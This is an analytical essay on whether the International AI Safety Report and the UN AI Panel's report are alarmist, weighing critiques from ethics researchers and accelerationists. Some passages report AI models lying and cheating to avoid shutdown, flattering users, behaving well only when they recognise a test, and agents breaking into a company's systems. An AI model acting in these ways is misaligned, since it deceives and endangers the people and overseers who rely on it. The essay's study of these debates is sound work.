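# Are international AI risk assessments alarmist? The skeptics' charges against the reports' text and authorship

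## What are the international AI assessments, and what are they accused of?

In an international AI assessment, governments ask experts from many countries to review the scientific evidence on what artificial intelligence can do and what harm it may cause. Two groups produce such assessments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, a series chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Governments asked for it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and its full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Panel, which consists of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Both groups tell governments what the published research supports, and neither runs its own experiments.

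Critics call these reports, and the wider worry behind them, alarmist, but they agree on little else. Some think AI is already doing serious damage that the reports overlook, while others think AI is mostly beneficial and that the reports will stifle it.

### From a British discussion paper to a UN panel

The first document in the sequence, *Frontier AI*, was a UK government discussion paper rather than an international report. It was published in October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit, as background reading for the delegates. It defined "frontier AI" as general-purpose AI (models that can perform a wide variety of tasks) at or beyond the level of the most advanced models of the day, and it grouped the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The later reports use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining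 control is extremely costly or impossible.

The authors acknowledged that some experts think the risks are overstated, and that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to reach general human-level performance within twenty years. They also called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks*.

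At Bletchley on 2 November 2023, the European Union and 29 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to support an international report on the state of the science. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. The international report would have a "narrowly defined scope", the risks and capabilities of frontier models, which governments settled before any writer joined. Its writers would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. The UK commissioned Bengio as chair and promised him a secretariat.

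The interim report followed in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. Bengio wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that more than 70 experts contributed. They interpreted the mandate broadly, and the risks he listed included bias, toxic output, disinformation, economic disruption and environmental damage as well as loss of control.

The first full report appeared in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. Its 96 contributors kept that breadth, with sections on privacy, copyright and the environment as well as on biological attacks and loss of control. They stopped writing on 5 December 2024, and by publication the text was already behind recent developments. Bengio (2025) added a chair's note to the *International AI Safety Report* about o3, an OpenAI model whose early results included a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he had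 until recently thought out of reach.

Because of that kind of lag, the series added two shorter supplements, the Key Updates. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out in October 2025 and reviewed new AI capabilities and their implications for biological, cyber and oversight risks. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed a month later and covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk. The second full report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, before a summit in India, and narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

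The UN Panel has a different parent organization and a wider remit. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote, the panel's members assess the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as the risks, but may not cover military uses. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) accordingly covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights and child safety. The panel had about three months to produce it, counting from a first meeting in March 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. Bengio has a leading role in both bodies, and co-chairs the UN Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

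### Who writes the International AI Safety Report, and who decides

A good part of the argument about authorship turns on who holds the pen. The formal rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which applied to the interim and first full reports; Bengio and colleagues describe the review process for the 2026 edition. Put together, the procedure runs like this:

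1. The chair fixes the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The secretariat suggests names for the writing group, but the choice is his.
2. The writing group drafts the chapters, and outside specialists comment on early versions.
3. A consolidated draft goes to the senior advisers, to companies and civil society organisations, and to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and intergovernmental bodies nominate. In 2026 the company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation were among the civil society reviewers.
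4. The writers consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate", which leaves the judgement with the writers.
5. The Expert Advisory Panel sees a near-final version. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides, and under the 2024 rules a member who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The secretariat handles the administration. Its staff come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and from Mila, a Montreal research institute that names Bengio as its founder.

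Bengio therefore has the final say. The 2024 rules give him authority over the scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, down to the wording. In both full editions the contributors state that the writers, under his leadership, had full discretion over the text. Governments can comment on it but cannot veto it. The UK government has described the interim report as "overseen" by the Expert Advisory Panel, but that word is too strong, because the panel's formal power is to advise. The panel did have some influence, though, as Bengio thanked it in his foreword to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) for "initially shaping the report's scope".

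Bengio has named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the inspiration for the AI assessments. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but nobody does this for the AI assessments. A government therefore cannot tone down a passage it finds embarrassing or overblown.

Fewer than a third of the 96 experts advertised for the 2025 report wrote it. The contributor list consists of one chair, 30 people who led or did the drafting, 32 senior advisers and 33 members of the Expert Advisory Panel. In 2026 the drafting team was 33 people plus Bengio. The United States had a nominee on the 2025 panel but is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition. Listed contributors do not necessarily endorse every sentence, either. The 2025 contributors state that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and according to the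 disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of any particular individual among them, including the chair.

The reports' writers may not make policy recommendations. They may describe a measure, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, and weigh the evidence that it works, but they may not tell a government to require it. This rule protects the reports from the complaint that they prescribe policy, but not from the complaint that they steer ministers, which a writer can still do by choosing which dangers to put first.

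### The camps

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, institutes and funders whose main concern is severe risk from advanced AI. They worry about AI-assisted biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control. The most extreme concern is existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its future prospects. Many of them came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. They differ widely on how likely a catastrophe is. But they mostly agree that society cannot learn about this kind of risk by trial and error, because it might not recover from the first error, and that people therefore have to reason to some extent without waiting for the evidence.

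AI ethics researchers study the damage AI does now, the power relations around it, and the people who build and deploy it. Their subjects include discrimination by automated decision systems, violations of privacy, treatment of the low-paid workers who label training data, and the energy and water that data centres use. They come from law, sociology and linguistics as well as computer science. None of them thinks AI is harmless. They object that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the people AI is hurting today and from the companies responsible, and shifts the blame to a hypothetical machine.

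Accelerationists believe that faster AI development is good in itself and that most safety regulation does harm. The name of the best-known accelerationist movement, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", is a retort to effective altruism. Accelerationists argue that delay also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a cure that AI would have found sooner, and that regulators overlook these deaths when they consider only the risks of building AI. Many industry figures who dislike the assessments are not accelerationists. Some think today's systems are too limited to be dangerous in the ways the safety community fears.

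The assessments' contributors include skeptics. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for attacking inflated claims about AI, reviewed the 2023 discussion paper and served as a senior adviser on both full reports.

### The charges, and what would bear them out

The most common complaint is that the reports contain too much speculation about catastrophe. In its strongest form, the charge is that they give prominence to outcomes nobody has ever observed, supporting them with laboratory demonstrations, forecasts and chains of argument. Skeptics say that busy ministers then mistake prominence for probability, so scenarios with little evidence compete with well-documented harms and sometimes take priority over them.

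Page counts alone cannot settle whether the reports are alarmist, because experts asked by governments to review frontier risks will write mostly about those risks. Better evidence for the charge would be wording that presents an outcome as likely when the underlying studies show only that it is possible, or the omission of sceptical findings. Careful hedging and a fair account of the sceptics' views would count against it. Events since publication also matter, but a few years without a catastrophe are little evidence against a warning that one is possible but improbable. The intermediate claims are easier to check: whether AI systems gained the abilities in question, whether they misbehave outside the laboratory, and whether safeguards work.

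A second group of critics says the authorship is too narrow. They argue that most people who spend their careers on catastrophic AI risk already found the case for it persuasive, so a writing group full of them will continue to find it persuasive, and like-minded reviewers will not catch their errors. The charge is stronger if the writers cluster in a few institutes with the same funders, or if known sceptics appear only in roles without drafting power. It is weaker if people with a record of disagreeing with the safety community helped write the contested passages. The number of nominating countries is almost irrelevant, because nominees do not draft the text. Evidence of narrow authorship is a reason to check the text more carefully, but a narrow group can still be right. To show actual bias, a critic has to identify something that a broader group would have written differently.

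The reports are also accused of AI hype, which means exaggerating what AI can do or soon will do, whether as a benefit or a danger. Warning that a product might overthrow its makers also advertises how powerful it is. Critics argue that companies gain from that impression, and that an assessment backed by some thirty governments gives a sales pitch scientific authority. Evidence for the charge would include passages that take developers' claims about their own models at face value, companies citing the reports to attract money or friendly rules, and a measurable loss of attention to present harms. Evidence against it would include frank reporting of what AI does badly, such as the finding by Bengio and colleagues in October 2025 that success rates on realistic workplace tasks remained low. The charge also depends on whether AI systems turn out to have the abilities described, because an accurate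 description is not hype, even if companies profit from it.

Critics who make the same charge can want opposite things. AI ethics researchers who object to how much space the reports give to catastrophic risks typically want governments to regulate present harms more firmly, while accelerationists who make the same objection want governments to regulate less.

### What a criticism is aimed at

Much of the confusion in this debate arises because critics, or the people who quote them, are mistaken about what a criticism applies to. A criticism may concern a report's text, meaning its claims, emphasis and wording. A reader can test such a criticism by comparing the report with the studies it cites.

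The charge may instead concern the process, such as who chose the experts, who paid, and who could overrule whom. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that when the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel, a US official objected to "the nontransparent way" its members had been selected. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, replied in effect that the 40 members had been chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. Whoever is right, the dispute is only about selection. The panel had not yet written anything, and nothing it wrote later could change how transparent the selection was.

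Critics may instead be attacking talk of AI catastrophe in general. Some of the best-known attacks on "AI doom" date from the spring and summer of 2023, when open letters were warning of human extinction. They cannot have been about the assessments, because the interim report was still a year away. They may still apply to the assessments, since a chapter on loss of control is no better than the arguments it rests on, but anyone who quotes them for this purpose also has to show that the assessments rely on the arguments under attack.

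Complaints about scope are hard to classify because they concern both the text and the process. Someone who wants more about discrimination and less about bioweapons disagrees partly with the governments that chose frontier AI as the subject at Bletchley, and partly with Bengio, who under the 2024 rules had the final say on what the report would cover.

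## What do AI ethics researchers object to?

Roel Dobbe published a reply to the International AI Safety Report in February 2025, a week after the first full edition came out. Eryk Salvaggio published a reply to the UN Panel's preliminary report in July 2026. Most AI ethics writing on catastrophe is about the idea in general, but these two essays criticise actual assessments, so readers can check the criticisms against the reports. Dobbe thinks the experts look for safety in the wrong place, and Salvaggio thinks they leave out the people who build AI, but neither calls them alarmist.

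### Dobbe: no model is safe on its own

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) of Delft University of Technology bases his argument on system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with software-controlled machinery for decades. He draws heavily on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field.

He starts from the premise that safety is a property of a whole system, which includes the model, the software around it, the operators, the people it affects and the rules they all work under. Nobody can tell whether the system is safe without examining how these parts behave together in their actual setting. For instance, a chatbot that gives a wrong drug dose is far more dangerous if a patient acts on it alone than if a pharmacist checks every answer.

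Dobbe objects to the definitions in the 2025 report's glossary. It has no entry for "AI system". The entry for "system" covers models plus components such as interfaces and content filters, but leaves out the users. The entry for "safety" is mainly about avoiding "harmful outputs". Dobbe worries that people who adopt these definitions will look for remedies within the system as defined, such as a better filter, and overlook staff training, operating procedures or a ban.

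He is right about the glossary, and the United Nations panel has since agreed with the principle, writing that evaluators must examine the deployed system, "including model, tools, environment and users". Still, some hazards come from the model itself. If a model can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, every product built on it may be able to do the same. And when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), nobody is in charge of the systems that strangers build with them. The panel rates a developer's ability to prevent misuse of such models as "almost none". In these cases, the model before release is the last thing anyone can inspect and fix, which is a good reason to study models even if safety is a property of systems.

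Dobbe next argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Facial recognition can work perfectly for someone who uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but planes still fly safely because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. He argues that the 2025 report confuses safety with reliability, and cites its conclusion that no current method can "reliably prevent even overtly unsafe" behaviour.

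That sentence is weak evidence for Dobbe's charge, because "reliably" there describes how dependable a safeguard is, and an undependable safeguard is a problem under any theory of safety. The report's risk categories also separate the two ideas. One category, malicious use, covers harm from AI that does exactly what its user wants, as in Dobbe's own facial recognition example. His charge fits the part on risk mitigation better, because that part deals mainly with technical methods.

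Dobbe also objects to how the 2025 report describes malfunctions, a category that includes unreliability, bias and loss of control. The report says that malfunctions can do serious harm even when users intend none. Dobbe asks whose intentions matter. He argues that a layperson cannot be expected to spot a fault in a language model, but a developer who knows that a kind of failure occurs can foresee the damage. A user who is blamed anyway becomes what Dobbe, borrowing a term, calls a "moral crumple zone". The reply is that the report sorts risks by cause and does not assign liability. Dobbe half concedes this, since he claims only that the passage "could be read" as shifting responsibility.

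Dobbe's case is most persuasive on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but software has no such limit, so its makers keep adding functions. When something goes wrong, they tend to patch it with another layer instead of revisiting the design. The limit becomes how much people can understand. Dobbe regards general-purpose AI as the extreme case, because nobody can say in full what such a model should do, or even what it should not do. Developers then try to correct the finished model, for example by having people rate its outputs and training it to produce more of what they liked. In his view, this may make the model more reliable, but it cannot show that a system containing the model is safe.

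Much of the evidence for this comes from the 2025 report itself. It acknowledges that developers understand little of how their models work inside, and that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. It also acknowledges that nobody can offer the quantitative guarantees that other safety-critical industries expect. Dobbe writes that the weakness of the available methods "should alarm policy makers". He wants the report to alarm them more, but about a different problem.

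Dobbe is less convincing on scale. He agrees that it is a mistake to equate bigger models with better ones, and objects that the report treats scaling as potentially pivotal to progress, though he grants that it records the disagreement among experts. Progress since then has been fast. By the United Nations panel's figures, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. This only partly answers Dobbe's objection, because the panel credits new training techniques and extra computation when models answer, which are not the same as larger models. He also predicted that more efficient models would not reduce the total use of computing power, because cheaper AI attracts more use. That prediction has held up well so far. The panel puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at roughly $150 billion in 2023 and a projected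 $770 billion in 2026.

One of Dobbe's complaints is that the report lists risks without discussing how complete the list is or how the risks were chosen. The published rules left the decision to the chair, but that does not explain why copyright made the list and some other problem did not. Dobbe's case would be stronger if he named a missing risk, but he names none, and the 2025 list was long, ranging from bioweapons to privacy, market concentration and environmental damage. The complaint has more force against the 2026 edition, which dropped bias and the environment.

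All this leads to his conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. The argument has three steps:

1. A claim that software is safe means nothing without a context of use.
2. A general-purpose model has no fixed context of use.
3. Therefore nobody can establish that such a model is safe as such.

The argument is sound, but the word "oxymoron" suggests the stronger claim that anything built with general-purpose AI is unsafe. Dobbe's premises count against that claim. If a fallible weather forecast can be part of safe aviation, a fallible language model can be part of a safe hospital, provided the hospital limits what the model does and people check the results. Dobbe asks whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe and answers "In some ways, yes", which is about as much as his premises support.

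He advises building simpler, specialised systems for many safety-critical jobs. The United Nations panel similarly finds that, in medicine, specialised diagnostic tools fit existing regulation and general-purpose AI is better suited to paperwork. But people already use general-purpose chatbots for medical questions, and one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. Governments therefore need to know how these models behave even in settings where no safety engineer would have installed one.

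Dobbe is mostly a friendly critic, and he was later one of the informal reviewers of the 2026 edition. He calls the main conclusions of the 2025 report "quite comprehensive and informative". He credits the report with pointing out how much less governments know than companies do, and how competition pushes companies to neglect risk management. The report even mentions system safety at the start of the part on risk mitigation, though he regrets that the executive summary does not.

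### Salvaggio: where did the designers go?

Dobbe objects to what the 2025 report counts as a system. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026), who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, objects to what the UN Panel's definition of AI implies about who made it. He thinks the definition matters because countries without their own AI researchers may have nothing else to rely on. He compares it with three earlier definitions, two from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and one from the European Union's AI Act. The wording relevant to his argument is below.

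| Definition | Objectives | Autonomy | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | Systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | They set the objectives and design the system |
| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" | Nowhere |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Only by implication, as designers |
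| UN Panel, July 2026 | None | Systems produce outputs "with varying degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness" | Nowhere; the systems "perceive, learn and act" |

The UN Panel adds that modern systems "learn from experience represented by data". Salvaggio calls the result "the system from nowhere", a commercial product described as if it had no makers. He traces this partly to Bengio, whose "x-risk orientation" (x-risk means existential risk) he finds in the definition. He argues that people who warn of extinction and people who sell AI both picture the machine as an independent agent.

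The table shows that the wording changed, but it is poor evidence for the claim about Bengio. The OECD removed "human-defined" from its text in November 2023, more than two years before the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's members. The panel itself dropped "designed", which the EU had restored, and the mention of objectives. Both changes have ordinary explanations. A system that learns from examples can end up pursuing aims that nobody wrote down, so "human-defined objectives" describes it badly. Textbooks have for decades described AI in terms of agents that perceive and act.

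Salvaggio's account of the motive is a guess, and the dates count against it. Forty people signed the report as a broad consensus, and Salvaggio offers no draft, minutes or testimony to show that Bengio shaped this passage. Bengio was also not the only chair to talk about the fate of humanity. Maria Ressa, whose journalism Salvaggio contrasts with Bengio's advocacy, warned of risks "to our species" in the United Nations press release.

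More broadly, he charges that the people responsible for AI's harms are "effectively absent" from the report. He allows one exception, a sentence on page 38 that calls design and deployment decisions "the primary drivers of harm", but there are others. The United Nations panel writes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". It describes AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable", and says that developers' choices after the initial training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive. It asks for legal incentives for companies to build safer systems, and warns that teaching the public about AI is no substitute for "developer responsibility".

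Another critic read the same report differently. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, an article mainly about the panel's funding, says one of the report's strengths is its insistence that AI's effects depend on human and institutional choices. Panel members have used the findings in a similar way. *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* (Johnson, 2026) describes a session on legal responsibility at the UN's July summit in Geneva, where panel member Sonia Livingstone presented the evidence on sexual deepfakes of children.

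Salvaggio does have a case on particular sentences and omissions. The panel writes that "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy", meaning exaggerated flattery, to prolong conversations. This wording leaves out the companies that chose training methods that rewarded flattery and released the resulting chatbots. The panel also says very little about the workers who label data and moderate content. It mentions human-labelled data as "a bottleneck" and lists data annotation as part of a supply chain that needs more study, but it does not discuss wages or working conditions. Salvaggio also complains that the panel treats copyright only as an obstacle to building AI. This is nearly right, although the panel does include how copyright law should adapt in a list of open questions.

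He is wrong to say that the chapter on evidence relies on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, without acknowledging their limits. The chapter's first section is largely about those limits. Models may have memorised the answers, many tests have become too easy, and some models can tell when they are being tested. His narrower point, that a good exam score does not show someone can do a job, is fairer.

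The deepest disagreement is about what it means to engineer a behaviour. The panel reports that models have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down. Salvaggio answers that developers prompted the models with language that did not rule out lying as a way to reach their objectives, and that the panel "mistakes engineered behavior for emergent behavior". But developers can cause a behaviour without choosing or foreseeing it. Courts hold a carmaker responsible for brake failures it did not intend. Someone can therefore accept everything Salvaggio says about accountability and still worry that AI will do things its makers neither wanted nor expected. That worry gives the public another reason to hold the makers to account.

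Salvaggio would like the panel to follow the climate scientists of the IPCC, who repeatedly state that human activity causes global warming. This seems reasonable, since replacing "chatbots have developed sycophancy" with a sentence about how companies trained them would make the report more accurate without weakening any of its warnings.

Almost all of this criticism concerns the text. The exception is a phrase Salvaggio quotes from the co-chairs' introductory letter, that humans "do not control these systems". The United Nations published that letter as a personal message from Bengio and Ressa, so it is evidence of what they think, not of what forty members agreed.

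### The arguments they inherited

Dobbe and Salvaggio were adapting arguments that other critics had made before any assessment existed. In July 2023, for example, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). They pointed out that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They also noted that the British government had just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, and they feared that a narrow group was setting the priorities of a whole field.

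*AI safety on whose terms?* argued that the technical agenda was already "inadequate" and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this approach means studying AI's risks as part of the broader social systems in which it operates. Dobbe's first premise is a more exact version of this idea.

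Lazar and Nelson were criticising a research agenda and could not have had the international reports in mind. But the taskforce they mention grew into the AI Security Institute, which helps to staff the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. The best answer to them is that social measures cannot replace technical work on some questions. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, that test will mislead every auditor and regulator who relies on it, however well the surrounding institutions work. Lazar and Nelson could accept this, since they call the technical agenda inadequate rather than useless.

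The critics also disputed who gets to define "safety". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as using the word to mean limiting the use of data, having independent institutions audit companies, and dealing with discrimination and bias. Wang connects this usage to conventional safety science. On that reading, an official meaning of the word already included the critics' concerns, so they were not trying to stretch it.

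In a letter of 30 October 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations protested to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the Bletchley summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* lists Mozilla and the AI Now Institute among the signatories. In the passage that UNI Global Union reproduces, the signatories call the summit a closed-door event "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules.

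This is as close as the older arguments come to a charge of alarmism. It applies mainly to how a summit was run, because governments did not agree to support an international report until three days after the letter. But the letter is still relevant to the assessments, because its signatories objected to the guest list of the same summit at which governments limited the report to frontier AI.

In its defence, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists civil society and academia among the participants. The government also pointed to wider discussions beforehand, hosted by the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, an industry association. So it did consult beyond the summit, but none of the four hosts represents workers or people wrongly refused a benefit by an automated system. The signatories may have got more than they expected, since the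 interim report covered bias and environmental damage and the Mozilla Foundation later reviewed the 2026 edition.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, criticized the motives for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* appeared in April 2024, a month before the interim report. They first argue that nobody can test AGI for safety, since nobody has defined what it is supposed to do. They then ask why so many companies treat building it as an obvious goal.

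Gebru and Torres attribute the effort to build AGI to a group of overlapping ideologies, seven of which give the acronym TESCREAL. They include transhumanism (the project of enhancing human beings through technology), effective altruism, and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority). Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century and argue that its discriminatory attitudes survive in the effort to build AGI. They also argue that talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity helps the builders evade accountability. They recommend that researchers work on well-defined tasks for which engineers can write safety procedures.

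The history cannot show that people who took up the subject are mistaken, though it may explain why some of them did. Experiments can test whether a model usefully helps someone make a biological weapon, and the result does not depend on what the experimenter thinks about the far future. The bundle also groups people who want to stop AGI with people who want it as soon as possible, and those two groups give governments opposite advice. To use the paper against the international assessments, a critic would have to find a passage in them that fails without one of these ideologies. Gebru and Torres did not attempt this, and in April 2024 they could not have. Their point about testing does apply to the assessments, and it does not depend on the history. Dobbe made nearly the same point ten months later on engineering grounds alone.

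### Which alarm to raise

These critics mostly want governments to do more. Dobbe offered his paper as input to the EU's Code of Practice, which helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the AI Act, and warned that product standards alone would never be enough. Salvaggio wants the public to have a say in what AI companies build. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted the people affected by AI to be included when governments discussed the rules.

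Some AI ethics researchers think the assessments are too mild. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation, acknowledges that the UN panel linked chatbots to real deaths and psychological trauma, but objects that the panel declined to name the cause, which the foundation believes is profit. It argues that companies make money by holding the attention of lonely people and will keep doing so until the incentive changes. The panel's defenders can point out that it is not allowed to prescribe policy, but this only partly excuses the omission, because the panel could identify a cause without prescribing a remedy. A better defence is that the panel does sometimes discuss commercial motives, for instance when it urges governments to address the infrastructure that makes disinformation "profitable and persuasive".

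The critics agree less on whether a broader idea of safety would satisfy them. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if the field exists to prevent harm from AI, it includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy, and that researchers should judge each effort on its merits. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds "significant overlap" between what the different groups want. People who think this way would see a longer and better chapter on discrimination as a real improvement to an assessment.

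Giving more pages to present harms might do little to satisfy Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society. In November 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech timed to coincide with the Bletchley summit, calling for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Many people applauded her for including present harms. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that the speech still based policy on the goal of "safe AI". That objection applies to any report with "AI Safety" in its title, however its pages are divided.

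## What do industry figures, accelerationists and the US government object to?

AI ethics researchers mostly want governments to regulate AI companies more. Many investors, technology executives and officials in Donald Trump's administration want less regulation, but they too complain about talk of catastrophe. They argue that current AI is nowhere near able to act dangerously on its own, that established companies spread fear because they want rules that shut out rivals, and that caution causes deaths, reduces economic growth and loses America its lead over China. They often make all three arguments in the same speech.

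These arguments are separate and sometimes conflict. For example, if today's AI is feeble, delaying it does little harm. A fear can also be well founded even if someone profits from it, as smoke alarm sellers profit from the fear of fire.

Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* answers many of these points one by one. He wrote the essay in mid-2024, about seven months after he began chairing the International AI Safety Report. But he wrote it on his own behalf, so a weak reply in it weakens his case and not necessarily the report.

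### Is AI anywhere near dangerous?

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, shared the Turing Award with Bengio and has debated him many times. He has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." He says language models lack abilities that even a cat has, such as planning and understanding the physical world. He expects machines to match people eventually through a different technical approach, and he thinks engineers will work out how to control such machines as they design them. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Neither remark was about an international assessment, and Ng made his eight years before governments commissioned one.

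The point of the Mars comparison is that people cannot usefully solve a problem before they know what form it will take. Bengio replied that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, and that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up. Most AI researchers, including Bengio, had not expected anything as capable as ChatGPT for decades. He conceded that the chatbots of 2024 reasoned and planned worse than people, but he thought the missing step might be to combine a language model's knowledge with the planning ability of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

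Events have favoured Bengio's view of timing. Models have become much better at reasoning since he wrote, and in July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is now hard to maintain that AI is nowhere near acting dangerously on its own. LeCun's view of human extinction can still be defended, because hacking a company is far from defeating humanity. His engineering point also still holds in part, because rules written for machines that nobody has built may fit them badly. Bengio more or less accepts this, and prefers laws that state principles and let a regulator adapt them, as in aviation.

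In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He argued that animals fight to survive because they evolved to do so, whereas AI is code that people own and control, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. Unlike LeCun's claim about current AI, this more sweeping claim could not be overturned by a new invention.

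Bengio answers that what matters is what a system can do and what goal it pursues, not whether it is alive or conscious. Someone could give an AI a dangerous goal, or it could acquire one as a side effect, because a system pursuing almost any objective will do better if nobody switches it off. This seems right. A chess program isn't alive, yet it still plays to capture its opponent's queen. But the argument shows only that dangerous goals are possible. Experiments are needed to find out how often training produces them, and Bengio acknowledges that scientists disagree about this.

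Andreessen also points out that electric lighting, cars and radio all set off moral panics, and he cites Pessimists Archive, a website that collects such episodes. He grants that a panic can form around a legitimate concern. But Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a technology's bad effects and, if so, why the archive leaves those people out. Without them, the archive can't show how often warnings turn out to be wrong.

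Andreessen's best question is what would falsify the warnings, and how anyone would know that they were "getting into a danger zone". In 2024 Bengio gave a partial answer. He admitted that nobody can model AI's future as scientists model the climate, and pointed instead to a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put a 5% probability on AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. He also used this figure against critics who compare the worry to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should govern what people do, since 5% isn't tiny. But the survey measures what researchers believe, and they could all be guessing. Bengio himself says that such numbers are not enough on their own to drive policy.

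By February 2026, Bengio could point to early signs of deception, cheating and models' awareness of their own situation. He mentioned them in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the second full report, and said that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year". Researchers can test for these behaviours, so the signs provide some of the hypotheses Andreessen asked for. Such tests don't test the prediction of catastrophe itself, and it is hard to see what could do that in advance.

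### Who gains from fear?

The best-known version of the argument about interests is also in Andreessen's essay. He borrows an idea that economists use to explain Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. It runs as follows:

1. "Baptists" sincerely believe that society needs new restrictions to prevent a disaster. For alcohol they were often devout Christians, and for AI they are people who fear extinction.
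2. "Bootleggers" expect to make money from the restrictions. For alcohol they were smugglers, and for AI they are chief executives who would like the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors.
3. The Bootleggers are more cynical and more skilful, so they shape the final rules.
4. The public therefore gets a cartel, whatever the Baptists intended.

Andreessen's example is the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the same banks ended up much larger. Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that companies bend regulation to serve themselves.

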